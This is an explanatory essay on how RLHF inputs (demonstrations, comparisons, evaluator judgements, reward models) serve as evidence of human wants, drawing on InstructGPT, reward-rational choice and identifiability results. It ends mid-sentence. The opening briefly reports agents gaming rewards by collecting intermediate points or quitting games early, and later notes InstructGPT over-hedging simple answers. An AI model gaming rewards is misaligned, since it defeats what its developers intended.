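# What demonstrations, comparisons, evaluator judgements and reward models each tell us about what people want

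## Where human input enters RLHF and what its standing means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's reactions to its behaviour instead of a goal that a programmer has written as a formula. Developers use it mostly on language models, the programs behind chatbots, which are first trained to predict the next word in text from the internet. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Somebody has to specify that reward, which is hard to do well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that collected intermediate rewards without achieving the actual goal, or quit a game early to avoid losing points. People can often recognise a good answer even if they could never write a formula for one, and RLHF relies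 on that ability.

The early experiments were on simulated robots and video games. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, and when it announced ChatGPT, it said it had used the methods of an earlier model, InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

The "human feedback" in RLHF covers several acts. An annotator, someone a developer pays or asks to work on model answers, may write an example of a good answer (a demonstration), choose the better of two answers (a comparison), or judge one answer against a scale or a rule (an evaluator judgement). The developer then fits a reward model, which computes a score for any answer, without human input at that step, that is meant to predict human judgements.

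An example helps distinguish these. A user asks how to treat a mild burn. Answer A is detailed and correct. It recommends cool running water for twenty minutes, removing rings before the skin swells, applying a loose clean dressing and avoiding ice, and it lists signs that call for a doctor. Answer B is short and correct, and recommends only the water and the dressing. Answer C is short and wrong because it recommends butter.

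### The pipeline in InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, OpenAI's general text predictor, and hired about 40 contractors as annotators after a screening test. Human input began with the prompts, the requests a model has to answer. Customers typed many of these into OpenAI's test page. At first, too few of them were instructions, because people seldom gave instructions to plain GPT-3, so the annotators also wrote prompts.

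In the first stage, an annotator read a prompt and wrote the answer that the model ought to give. For the burn question she might well write something like B, since the median demonstration on customers' prompts was only 39 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Supervised fine-tuning then trained GPT-3 to reproduce the demonstrations, which produced a first policy. "Policy" is the usual term for the model under training that produces the answers.

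Next, annotators ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, most of them written by the supervised policy. Ranking three answers in the order A, B, C gives three comparisons (A over B, A over C and B over C). A ranking of K answers gives K(K−1)/2, so nine answers give 36. The whole training set contains between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, but those from the same ranking are far from independent. When the team shuffled the pairs together as separate data points, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they switched to treating all the pairs from one prompt as a unit.

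The reward model was a copy of the supervised model with its last layer changed to output a single number, or score. Training raised the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. The difference between the two scores represented the log odds that an annotator would prefer that answer (the Bradley-Terry model). Because training depends only on these differences, the zero point is arbitrary, and the team set it at the average score of the demonstrations.

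In the last stage, the policy answered a customer's prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the policy towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving far from the supervised model. No annotator scored answers at this stage, so if the policy produced a fourth answer about the burn, perhaps one twice as long as A, its score would be the reward model's estimate of what an annotator would have preferred.

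Ouyang and colleagues report these sizes for the training sets:

| Stage | What annotators supplied on each prompt | Training prompts | Written by annotators | From customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A demonstration | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Policy training | Nothing | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 |

Annotators wrote nearly nine in ten of the prompts used for demonstrations, while four in five of the ranked prompts came from customers, so the two datasets cover different mixes of requests. The rankings also influenced the supervised model, because the team chose its final version by reward-model score. The team trained that model for 16 passes over the demonstrations, although its fit to held-out demonstrations began to worsen after the first pass.

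The team used evaluator judgements to measure how well the models performed. Annotators rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about whether it failed to follow the instruction, made up facts or gave harmful advice. For a while they also judged whether an answer was "potentially harmful" in general, but the team dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how somebody would eventually use the text. The main result again came from comparisons, in which annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time.

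### What later pipelines changed

RLHF is now one part of a longer process, which developers call post-training, and people write much less of the material. Tülu 3, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI trained in late 2024, shows the change of scale. According to Lambert, who worked on it, the recipe used about a million instruction examples, mostly from other language models, then about a million preference pairs, then some 10,000 prompts with "verifiable rewards", where a program checks the answer to a maths problem or similar task and no human preference is involved. DeepSeek R1, in 2025, relied much more on such checks. Its developers began with over 100,000 reasoning samples from one of their earlier checkpoints, ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until the gains levelled off, fine-tuned on about 800,000 filtered samples, and used reward models for general preferences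 in a final round. Several laboratories in 2026 train separate specialist models and then train a single model to match them all. Kimi K3 has nine such teachers, and Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 each have more than ten.

A demonstration in a current dataset may therefore not come from a person. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, assume that an "expert" supplies the demonstrations, typically a human but sometimes a large and well-aligned model. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that the other main uses of human effort today are writing prompts and working on tasks at the frontier of what models can do. Human demonstrations and comparisons are still useful for questions like the one about the burn, because a program can check arithmetic but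 has no answer key for whether A or B serves this user better.

### What people want, and which people

Which of the three answers the user wants depends on the sense of "want". Even ruling out C, which looks easier than choosing between the other two, depends on it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes several things with which a developer might try to align an AI system, and the choice among them can change which answer is best, even when the question is about a burned finger.

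Instructions are the most literal. If the user had asked for one sentence, C would comply and A would not. Intentions are what the user meant by the words, presumably relief for the burn. C fails on that reading, and the choice between A and B depends on whether she is reading at leisure or standing at the sink. Her actual preferences, which Gabriel calls revealed preferences because they show in behaviour, could favour C. If she grew up in a house where everyone put butter on burns, she may pick C with complete confidence. Gabriel points out that people prefer things that harm them, sometimes because they do not know the effect, and that they sometimes ask for little because they are used to getting little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that preferences can be underspecified, so there may be no settled preference for behaviour to reveal.

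Informed preferences are those she would have if she were rational and knew the relevant facts. These exclude C. Nobody can observe these preferences, so a developer has to start from the observed choice and correct it using some other source of information. Her interests are what is good for her, whether or not she would choose it. The warning signs in A might serve her interests even if, knowing everything about burns, she would still rather read the short version. Gabriel favors a further candidate, values, meaning what the system morally ought to do as a person or a society defines it. Values in this sense hardly bear on the question about a mild burn, but they would if the user asked how to keep a teacher from noticing the burns on a child.

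An annotator's comparison fits none of these neatly. It resembles a revealed preference, except that the annotator is choosing for someone else. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to infer the user's intent as best they could and to skip very unclear prompts, and they acknowledge that an annotator who sees only the prompt may infer wrongly. The comparison is closer to a record of one person's view of what another person would find useful.

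The number of people involved creates a second ambiguity. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that alignment research has tended to consider a single human operator, but a preference dataset combines choices from many people. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A nurse might choose response A for its warnings and a line cook might choose B for its speed, and a reward model trained on both choices will learn a position between theirs that possibly neither holds. The developers could not see most such disagreements because, to save money, they had only one annotator label most of the comparisons. "People" could also include the researchers who wrote the instructions, the customers who sent the prompts, the customers' own users, and everyone the product affects. Ouyang and colleagues say that they aligned the model with a particular reference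 group, and that no system can match everyone's preferences at once.

Gabriel argues that because people can be mistaken in what they do and believe, studying their existing choices cannot by itself settle what an AI system ought to do, even with better data. For example, excellent evidence that most users want B would still leave open whether the model should give them A.

### Four questions about any input

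The epistemic standing of an input is how far, and under what assumptions, it supports a conclusion about what people want. "Under what assumptions" is the part that usually goes missing. A choice of A over B supports the conclusion that users want detail only if the annotator read both answers, understood the user's situation and was not following a rule about length. Four questions bring such assumptions into the open:

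1. What did the person do?
2. What were the options?
3. What besides their wants could have produced the act?
4. How would an error show?

Asking what the person did shows that, for a reward-model score, nobody judged the text being scored. People ranked other texts, and a model extrapolated from those rankings. The same question distinguishes an annotator who writes B from one who picks B out of a list and one who gives B a 6 out of 7. A careless summary would describe all three as "preferring B".

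What a choice tells us depends on the options available. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer in a preference dataset is merely better than the alternatives shown. If the only alternative to C were an answer that recommended toothpaste, an annotator might reasonably choose C, and the dataset would record the answer recommending butter as preferred. The option set is harder to identify for a demonstration. It might be every answer the annotator could have typed, or only the ones she thought of.

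Annotators' comparisons can reflect their instructions as well as their own preferences. InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much, giving several possible answers to a simple question that had one fairly clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this was partly because they had told annotators to reward epistemic humility, which led annotators to favour cautious answers and the reward model to learn the pattern. Someone reading only the raw comparisons could easily have concluded that people like hedging. The instructions also changed during the project. Annotators had to put helpfulness to the user first when the training data was collected, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same annotator could reverse a ranking without any change in what she wanted.

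Different errors need different checks. Having a second annotator repeat the comparison will reveal a slip of the mouse. But if annotators share a false belief, such as trusting butter, they will all agree on C, and only a check against medical knowledge will expose the mistake. If they misread the user's purpose, only the user could correct them, and she doesn't take part in the comparison. Agreement rates, the most common check, reveal slips but rarely reveal the other two errors. They also count differences of taste as errors.

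### One kind of evidence or several

Researchers disagree about how much these questions should separate the inputs. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat all human behaviour alike, as an approximately rational choice from a set of options and therefore as evidence about a single reward function in the person's mind. A comparison is a choice between two things shown on a screen, and a demonstration is a choice among everything the person could have done. Even switching a robot off counts, because the person could have let it carry on. On this view, inputs differ in how noisy they are and in how much they narrow down the reward, and a learner can combine them all. The approach is still in use. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) models demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and off-switch presses in this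 way, and Zeng and colleagues describe both written answers and preference labels as human choices.

The opposing view is that writing, choosing and judging are different sorts of act, and that each needs its own account before anyone combines them. Kaufmann and colleagues note that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer from a machine, which supports this view. Someone who holds ice to her own burns out of habit may want a chatbot to recommend water. More demonstrations from her would only add evidence of the habit, so "noise" is a poor word for it. Evaluator judgements are difficult for a different reason. An annotator who marks C as harmful advice is reporting a belief about butter, and that report has to be reinterpreted before it can count as a choice among options. Jeon and colleagues offer such a reinterpretation for praise and punishment of a robot, which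 they read as a choice between what the robot did and what the person had expected of it, although the person never saw the second option.

Defenders of the unified view can reply that they need not use the same option set or noise level for every input. If annotators write short answers because typing is tiring, the model can include that effort. This reply is fair, but it leaves open whether anyone can establish the right option set independently of the data it is meant to explain. If a modeller can revise the options after seeing the choices, almost any behaviour can be made to look rational. Jeon and colleagues also warn that relying on an implicit option set is risky, because nobody observes it and a wrong guess can lead to wrong inferences.

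Suppose an annotator writes B when asked for a demonstration, and the next day prefers A to B when she sees them side by side. A learner that treats both acts as choices between A and B will treat them as conflicting evidence about one reward and fit a compromise. But if B was just what she could write in the time she had, her demonstration wasn't evidence that she preferred B to A, and the compromise scores A too low.

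## Treating every input as a choice among options

If an annotator writes answer B one day and prefers answer A to B the next, whether she has contradicted herself depends on the rule used to infer reward from her actions. Jeon and colleagues propose a rule called reward-rational choice. They developed it for robots, so the behaviour in their examples is mostly a path across a room, but it applies to chatbot answers with little change. A modeller has to specify which options the person could have chosen, what behaviour each option corresponds to, and how reliably the person picks options with high reward.

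### The choice formula

The first ingredient is the option set, and the second is a grounding function, which connects each option to behaviour. A learner needs this function because reward is defined over behaviour, and people often express what they want in other ways. In a comparison the grounding is trivial because each answer maps to itself. An instruction such as "Do not go into the water" has no reward of its own, so Jeon and colleagues ground it in all the routes that avoid the water. Treating the instruction as a choice among possible instructions also lets a robot learn from what the person didn't say. For example, the robot could avoid the water by never moving, but a person who wanted that would have told it to stay still.

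The third ingredient is beta, which measures how consistently the person picks high-reward options. Together they give the Boltzmann choice model:

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

Here c is the chosen option, r is the reward function, the curly C is the option set and ψ is the grounding function. The numerator grows with the reward of the option the person chose. The denominator sums the same quantity over every option she had, so the probability of a choice depends on its alternatives as well as its own reward. When beta is zero, she chooses at random. As beta grows, she picks the best option more reliably, and in the limit her choice becomes a constraint that the chosen option has at least as much reward as any other in the set.

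Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form from the assumption that a person, on average, gets within some fixed distance of the best available reward. Many patterns of choice fit that assumption. The Boltzmann model is the one with the greatest entropy, meaning that it assumes the least structure beyond the average shortfall. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller beta. This derivation is a reason to use the formula when nothing else is known about someone's mistakes, but it isn't evidence that people's mistakes follow the formula.

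To learn from a choice, the learner runs the formula backwards with Bayes' rule:

$$P(r \mid c) \propto P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C})\, P(r)$$

Bayesian inference starts with a probability for each candidate reward function, multiplies each by the probability that a person with that reward would have made the observed choice, and rescales the results to add up to one. A choice is therefore informative to the extent that its probability differs between the candidate reward functions.

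### Two options give the Bradley-Terry model

If the option set contains only A and B, dividing the top and bottom of the formula by the exponential of A's term leaves

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))\big)}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which developers usually use to train reward models. If two answers are equally good, each has a probability of one half of being chosen. With beta at 1, a one-point advantage in reward raises that probability to 0.73, and a three-point advantage raises it to 0.95. The log odds equal beta times the reward difference, which is why a difference in scores from InstructGPT's reward model could be read as log odds.

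Zeng and colleagues derive the same formula from the economics of discrete choice. They suppose that a person perceives each option's reward plus a random disturbance and always picks whichever option looks better at that moment. If the disturbances are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell shape with a longer tail to the right, their difference follows the logistic curve above. Here the annotator's choices vary because her perception varies, whereas in the derivation from a fixed shortfall she does not always reach the best option. Both accounts lead to the same formula, so choice data that fit it cannot show which is right.

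### Demonstrations and hand-written rewards

In a demonstration, the options are everything the person could have done, and she searches through them herself. Nobody could show an annotator every possible answer about a burn, but if she has effectively considered them all, her single demonstration ranks one answer above an enormous number of others. The formula assumes she made that search, whether or not she did.

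A hand-written reward is also a choice among options, though less obviously, because the formula seems to state outright what the developer wants. She chose it from the formulas she might have written, presumably because it produced good behaviour on the examples she had in mind. Jeon and colleagues therefore treat the formula as a proxy, grounded in the behaviour it produces in the training environment.

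Suppose a developer's reward formula gives an answer about burns one point for each warning sign it lists, and she checks the formula on answers that list at most four. Taken literally, the formula makes an answer with forty warning signs ten times as good as an answer with four. But if we treat the formula as a choice she made, it supports only the conclusion that longer lists were better among the answers she checked. A reward that stops rising at five signs would have led to the same behaviour on those answers, so the learner should remain unsure about forty. Treating inputs as choices therefore has the advantage of giving the learner a reason to distrust an explicit statement outside the conditions in which its author tested it.

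Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their approach will not apply to every type of feedback. An evaluator judgement such as "6 out of 7" needs a grounding before the formula can be applied to it.

### The burn question in numbers

Suppose a learner knows that the annotator either wants detail or wants brevity, and considers the two equally likely. If she wants detail, answers A, B and C have rewards of 3, 2 and 0. If she wants brevity, they have rewards of 0, 2 and 2. In the second case she values the butter answer as highly as the correct short one, perhaps because she cares only about length, or perhaps because she does not know that butter is wrong. With beta at 1, the formula gives these probabilities when all three answers are options:

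| | A (detailed, correct) | B (short, correct) | C (short, wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward if she wants detail | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability that she writes it | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Reward if she wants brevity | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Probability that she writes it | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

She writes B. Somebody who wants brevity is more likely to write B (0.47) than somebody who wants detail (0.26), so the probability that she wants detail falls from 0.5 to 0.26/(0.26 + 0.47), or about 0.36.

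Now suppose that she could not have written A, because she did not know about removing rings or had only a minute. Her only options were then B and C, the butter answer. A person who wants detail writes B with probability 0.88, while a person who wants brevity is indifferent between the two and writes B with probability 0.5. The probability that she wants detail therefore rises to about 0.64. She wrote B in both cases and the candidate rewards were the same, but removing A from the options turned B from evidence against her wanting detail into evidence for it.

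A comparison leaves less room for this error because the learner is given the answers she chose between. A person who wants detail would choose A over B with probability 0.73, and a person who wants brevity would do so with probability 0.12. If she chooses A, the probability that she wants detail rises to about 0.86, again starting from even odds.

The same calculation applies to the annotator who wrote B and later chose A over B. If she could have written any of the three answers, the probability that she wants detail is 0.77 after both acts. If she could not have written A, both acts suggest she wants detail, and the probability reaches 0.92. So the shared model does not have to treat her acts as a conflict, provided it includes which answers she was able to write.

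More demonstrations will not correct a wrong option set. Suppose the same annotator answers five questions of this kind and writes the equivalent of B each time. A learner that wrongly includes A among her options ends up about 95% sure that she wants brevity, while one that correctly leaves A out ends up about 94% sure that she wants detail. Raising beta can make the error of including A worse. With A included and beta at 2, a single demonstration of B lowers the probability of "wants detail" to 0.19 instead of 0.36, because the learner now assumes that someone who wanted detail would rarely fail to provide it.

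### What unlimited data would determine

The burn learner had only two candidate rewards. In practice there are infinitely many, and a reward function is identifiable from some kind of data if an unlimited supply would single it out. For single answers the Boltzmann model gives a neat result. Dividing the probability that a person writes A by the probability that she writes B cancels the denominators, and taking logarithms gives

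$$\log \frac{P(\text{writes } A)}{P(\text{writes } B)} = \beta\,\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \log \frac{P(\text{prefers } A)}{P(\text{prefers } B)}$$

In the table, the annotator who wants detail writes A about 2.7 times as often as B, and she would choose A over B at the same ratio in a direct comparison. So if beta is the same for both acts and the option sets are right, unlimited demonstrations and unlimited comparisons determine the same thing, beta times the reward differences. The amount of data each needs can still differ greatly. Even the annotator who wants detail rarely writes C, so a learner would need many demonstrations to estimate its reward, but a comparison can show her C next to B at any time.

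Neither source determines the whole reward function. As with InstructGPT's scores, the zero point is arbitrary, so adding a constant to the rewards of every answer to a prompt fits the data equally well. Zeng and colleagues settle the constant by assuming that the reward of one reference answer is known. Without such an assumption, choices between answers to the same question can't show whether a good answer about burns is worth more than a good answer about tax. The data also can't separate beta from the size of the rewards, since doubling one and halving the other leaves every probability unchanged.

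The equality also depends on reward being the only thing that makes an answer more likely. Zeng and colleagues describe another model of choice, in which a person balances reward against staying close to a default way of acting. The model multiplies the probability that reward alone would give each option by the option's probability under the default. The log odds of writing answer A over B are then the reward term plus the log of the ratio of A's default probability to B's. We can estimate only this sum from demonstrations, so a strong habit of writing short answers would generate the same dataset as a strong desire for them, however large the dataset. Comparisons might have their own default, such as a tendency to click the answer on the left, but there is no reason to expect it to match the default for writing, and shuffling the positions would expose it.

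#### Tasks with several steps

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what each kind of data leaves undetermined in tasks that unfold over time. In these tasks, every step has its own reward, and an action may lead by chance to different situations. A chatbot that asks how large the burn is before giving advice faces a small task of this sort.

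One source of ambiguity is that reward can move between steps. Suppose a reward function adds a bonus when the chatbot learns the size of the burn, then deducts it, adjusted for the delay, when the chatbot gives advice. The total stays the same, so the best behaviour does too. Researchers call this potential shaping. Reward can also move between the possible results of an action. If the user might answer "small" or "large", a reward function can shift points from one reply to the other without affecting the value of asking, as long as the average stays the same.

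Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational person determine the reward function up to exactly these two changes. A perfectly optimal demonstrator reveals less. Even if she shows every optimal action, the learner can tell which actions are best in each situation but not by how much. Boltzmann comparisons can reveal more than either kind of demonstration. If a person compares every possible fragment of behaviour with every other, including single steps and the empty fragment, and the learner knows beta, the results determine the reward of every step that could occur. The empty fragment matters because its reward is zero, so the learner can measure other rewards against it. If the person compares only complete runs from the starting situation, some potential shaping remains possible.

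Comparisons from annotators who never make mistakes carry less information than noisy ones. Suppose someone who wants detail compares burn answer A with B and with C, a hundred times each, with beta at 1. She picks A over B about 73 times and A over C about 95 times, and the learner can work out from those frequencies that the second gap is three times the first. A flawless annotator picks A a hundred times in both cases, which gives the order but not the distances. Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage of noisy comparisons depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If annotators err because they are tired, or because they disagree with one another, the frequencies no longer measure how far apart the answers are. When most pairs have a single annotator, as in InstructGPT, the reward model learns from frequencies pooled across different people and prompts, and firm but opposite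 tastes can look like mild indifference.

The symmetry between demonstrations and comparisons also disappears when the noise is removed. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* shows that, for perfectly consistent people whose reward is a weighted sum of known features, unlimited comparisons leave a strictly smaller set of possible rewards than unlimited demonstrations. This is because an optimal demonstration only ranks the best behaviour above others from the same starting point, while comparisons can also rank two bad behaviours or two with different starting points. With only five queries of each type, however, demonstrations narrowed the rewards more in the study's example. The study also shows that if every behaviour available in an environment has the same amount of some feature, no amount of feedback from that environment can reveal the feature's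 weight. Likewise, a dataset in which every answer about burns recommended water would not reveal how much people value that recommendation.

How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the developer does with the reward. Skalse and colleagues show that most of these data sources are enough to find the best policy in the environment where people gave the feedback. Noiseless comparisons are an exception, because they reveal only the order of outcomes, which is not enough when actions have uncertain results. Using the learned reward in a different environment is much riskier. In their setting, a step's reward can depend on what happens next, so the data can leave the reward essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment responds differently to the same action. All their results also assume a known connection between what a person wants and what she does, and they caution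 that human demonstrations are rarely either perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from errors

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption. They suppose the learner knows what a person would do in every situation, and ask whether it could then work out what she wants.

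Their argument starts by dividing a person into a reward function and what they call a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all her skill, habits and biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person if together they produce exactly what she does. The learner sees only her behaviour and has to recover both the planner and the reward function from it.

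The theorem has a one-step proof. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the observed behaviour. So if the learner makes no assumptions about planners, it cannot tell from even complete knowledge of the annotator's behaviour whether she wants detail, brevity, butter or nothing at all. Drawing on earlier work about corrupted rewards, Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever policy an AI system then adopts, it cannot rule out a reward function under which its loss is at least half that of the worst possible mistake.

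A natural response is that a planner which ignores its input is absurd, and that a sensible learner would prefer simpler explanations. This is Occam's razor, and most of the paper is about why it does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then construct three explanations that fit any person:

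- She wants nothing, and her planner outputs her behaviour regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and her planner picks the most rewarding action at each moment.
- She wants to avoid doing what she does, and her planner picks the least rewarding action at each moment.

Each of these three explanations takes only a few lines of code beyond a description of the behaviour itself. Any compatible explanation must also be able to generate that behaviour, so none can be much shorter. The three are therefore among the simplest explanations in any reasonable programming language. A similar argument applies when we start from a sensible account of a person. If we flip the sign of everything she wants and give her a planner that pursues the opposite of its input, her behaviour is unchanged and the program is hardly any longer.

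The argument that simplicity leads the learner astray also depends on the sensible account being clearly more complicated than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and give qualitative reasons. A sensible account has to specify the size of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number, like the last digits of a social security number, shifts the price somebody will pay for chocolate. It also depends on judgements about rationality, which vary between people and can change when one person hears a good argument for the other side. And thousands of years of work on human rationality have not produced a simple method for inferring people's wants from their behaviour.

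This is the weakest part of the case. The sensible account is complicated, but a simpler one may not exist, since human behaviour is complicated too and every explanation has to reproduce it. Perhaps wants and biases are the most compact way to describe a person. The reasoning also seems to count against physics, where one could replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. A defender can answer that scientists have good reason to expect compact laws behind the data, and that it is far from clear that a brain contains anything like a single reward function.

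The reversal argument holds even if the conjecture fails. A strict ranking by length might still put the sensible account a few symbols ahead of the reversed one, but a difference that small is a weak basis for deciding whether somebody wants a thing or its opposite. Forbidding the three absurd explanations by name doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a rule that the planner and the reward must be about equally complex, and point out that one could satisfy it by using one absurd explanation in some situations and another in the rest.

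The practical lesson for RLHF is narrower than the theorem. Developers already exclude the mirror image by assuming that beta is positive, meaning that people choose better answers more often than worse ones. That assumption is very plausible, but no number of comparisons could establish it. In the remaining explanations, the annotator tries to pick good answers but systematically misjudges them.

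### What the chooser believed

False belief is the most familiar of these. Economists have long derived preferences from choices, an approach called revealed preference theory, which Paul Samuelson developed in the middle of the twentieth century. Critics such as the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Daniel Hausman object that a choice reveals a preference only given what the chooser believes about her options. Somebody who picks the butter answer because she thinks butter heals burns wants her finger to heal. A learner that assigns high reward to butter has recorded her mistake about medicine as a desire. The reward of 2 for answer C in the earlier table could likewise reflect either a desire or a mistaken belief, and the calculation would be the same in both cases.

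Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which the belief reverses the apparent want. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only if he holds one particular pair of cards, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win the money and be going by the odds, in which case she expects to win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by losing a large pot to him, in which case she has taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the cards and expects to lose.

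Watching Alice when she already knows Bob's cards would normally settle the question. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, but note that anyone who reasons this way already assumes a lot about how people's wants and beliefs are related. In principle, a learner could also look inside Alice's brain to see whether her decision depends on the cards or on Bob's manner, but it would then also have to interpret which part of her brain represents which.

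The choice formula can accommodate beliefs if the modeller grounds each option in what the chooser thought it would lead to, rather than what it would really lead to. For a comparison, the modeller must then decide whether to treat the annotator's choice of the butter answer as a choice of false advice or of advice she believed was correct. Her click doesn't show what she believed, but asking her about burns might.

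### Assumptions that could close the gap

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring what people want is hopeless. People do it all the time, often with similar results, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a want or a mistake. Proposals for giving them to a machine differ mainly in how much has to come from outside the data.

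The most direct approach is to state some assumptions explicitly. A later post, *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020), suggests giving an algorithm a handful of labelled examples, such as that anchoring on an irrelevant number is a bias, or that people are at least weakly rational. In the optimistic scenario, those few labels are enough for the algorithm to make sense of psychology papers, novels and encyclopaedias, and to learn the rest from them. Without labels, all that text is just more human behaviour, and the algorithm has no reason to take what a psychologist writes about bias as true.

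The pessimistic scenario is that wants and biases do not form separate groups for the algorithm to find. Armstrong thinks that anchoring is formally very close to a taste, and that it may have more in common with an ordinary preference than with hindsight bias. If so, the algorithm will keep misclassifying cases outside the range its examples cover, however intelligent it is. It is hard to know in advance which scenario is closer to the truth. The burn question includes an example of the difficulty. If an annotator prefers short answers because long ones tire her, it is unclear whether the tiredness keeps her from getting what she wants or is part of what she wants.

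Other researchers have tried to learn people's errors together with what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work that assumes particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and infers from behaviour both the strength of those biases and the person's preferences. They also describe a more flexible attempt, which they regard as promising, that starts from a nearly Boltzmann-rational planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. These methods are consistent with the theorem because each restricts the planner in advance, either with a list of biases or with a starting point close to rationality. They replace the assumption that errors are random with a better one. The burn learner could do the same by including "cannot write long answers" as a possible bias and estimating its strength, but it would need some data from situations where inability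 and a wish for brevity would lead to different acts.

Combining different inputs might provide such data. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin proposed comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the same wants lie behind both but the biases differ, then whatever changes between them is bias. Demonstrations and comparisons closely match doing and approving, so the annotator who writes B but prefers A would be especially informative. But the inference depends on her wants staying the same. If seeing A made her realise for the first time that she would like a list of warning signs, the method would wrongly count a change in what she wanted as bias. Martin expects a learner would still need some explicit information about what counts as a bias, though perhaps much less than with one source.

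### Differences in degree and differences in kind

The formula puts demonstrations, where a person writes an answer, and comparisons, where a person chooses between two, on the same scale. A learner can therefore calculate how far each should shift its beliefs.

However, fitting the formula is weak evidence that an act really was a choice of this sort, because the modeller can adjust so many of the settings. If an annotator mostly writes B, the modeller can say that she wants brevity, that A was not available, that she writes briefly by default, or that she is careless and beta is low. All four explanations have the same mathematical form, but they lead to different predictions about what she would choose if she saw A on a screen, and so to different scores for A.

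Whether demonstrations and comparisons are different kinds of evidence therefore depends on how researchers choose the option set and the default for writing. Suppose they collected demonstrations and comparisons on the same prompts, and adjusted the option set or the default in advance using an independent measurement, such as how the answers change when annotators dictate them or have an extra ten minutes. If the adjusted demonstrations then predicted the comparisons, researchers would have good reason to treat both as evidence of one reward function, differing only in quality and coverage. If the only settings that worked were those chosen after seeing both datasets, the common formula would only record the mismatch, and writing and comparing would each need a separate explanation.

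Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand. The burn learner's arithmetic was correct, but it still became 95% sure of the wrong answer. Avoiding that error required information about how people write demonstrations, specifically whether the annotator could have written A.

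## What a demonstration shows

An annotator who writes answer B sees only a prompt and an empty text box. If she leaves out the advice about rings, she may have rejected it, forgotten it or never heard it, and the text doesn't show which, so a demonstration is hard to interpret as a choice. But it is the only human input that can contain something the model has never produced, and the first stage of InstructGPT's training relied on that.

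### Texts that look like demonstrations

Suppose the model produces C, and the annotator replaces "butter" with "cool running water". If the developer stores both versions, the change is a correction. It is strong evidence that she objects to butter, but weak evidence about every other word, because she may have left the rest alone either because she approved of it or to save effort. If the developer stores only the final text, it is an edited model answer, which can't be told apart from a demonstration in the dataset even though the model wrote most of it.

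An ideal reference answer is written for a different reader, a grader who marks other answers against it. Lambert reproduces a prompt for a language model to write marking criteria for science questions. The reference answer supplies the key facts, although according to the prompt it may not be exhaustive. A reference answer about burns might list every sign of infection and still be a poor reply to someone who has just been burned.

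### What supervised fine-tuning copies

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the policy to make the demonstrations more probable. Its objective, or loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta\big(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}\big)\right]$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the annotator's answer, and π_θ is the probability the policy assigns to the next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. The loss is low when the policy assigns high probability to each token of the answer. Lambert notes that developers use the same loss to train a model on internet text, except that here they leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to write answers and not questions.

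Zeng and colleagues show what this objective aims at. Minimising it is equivalent to minimising

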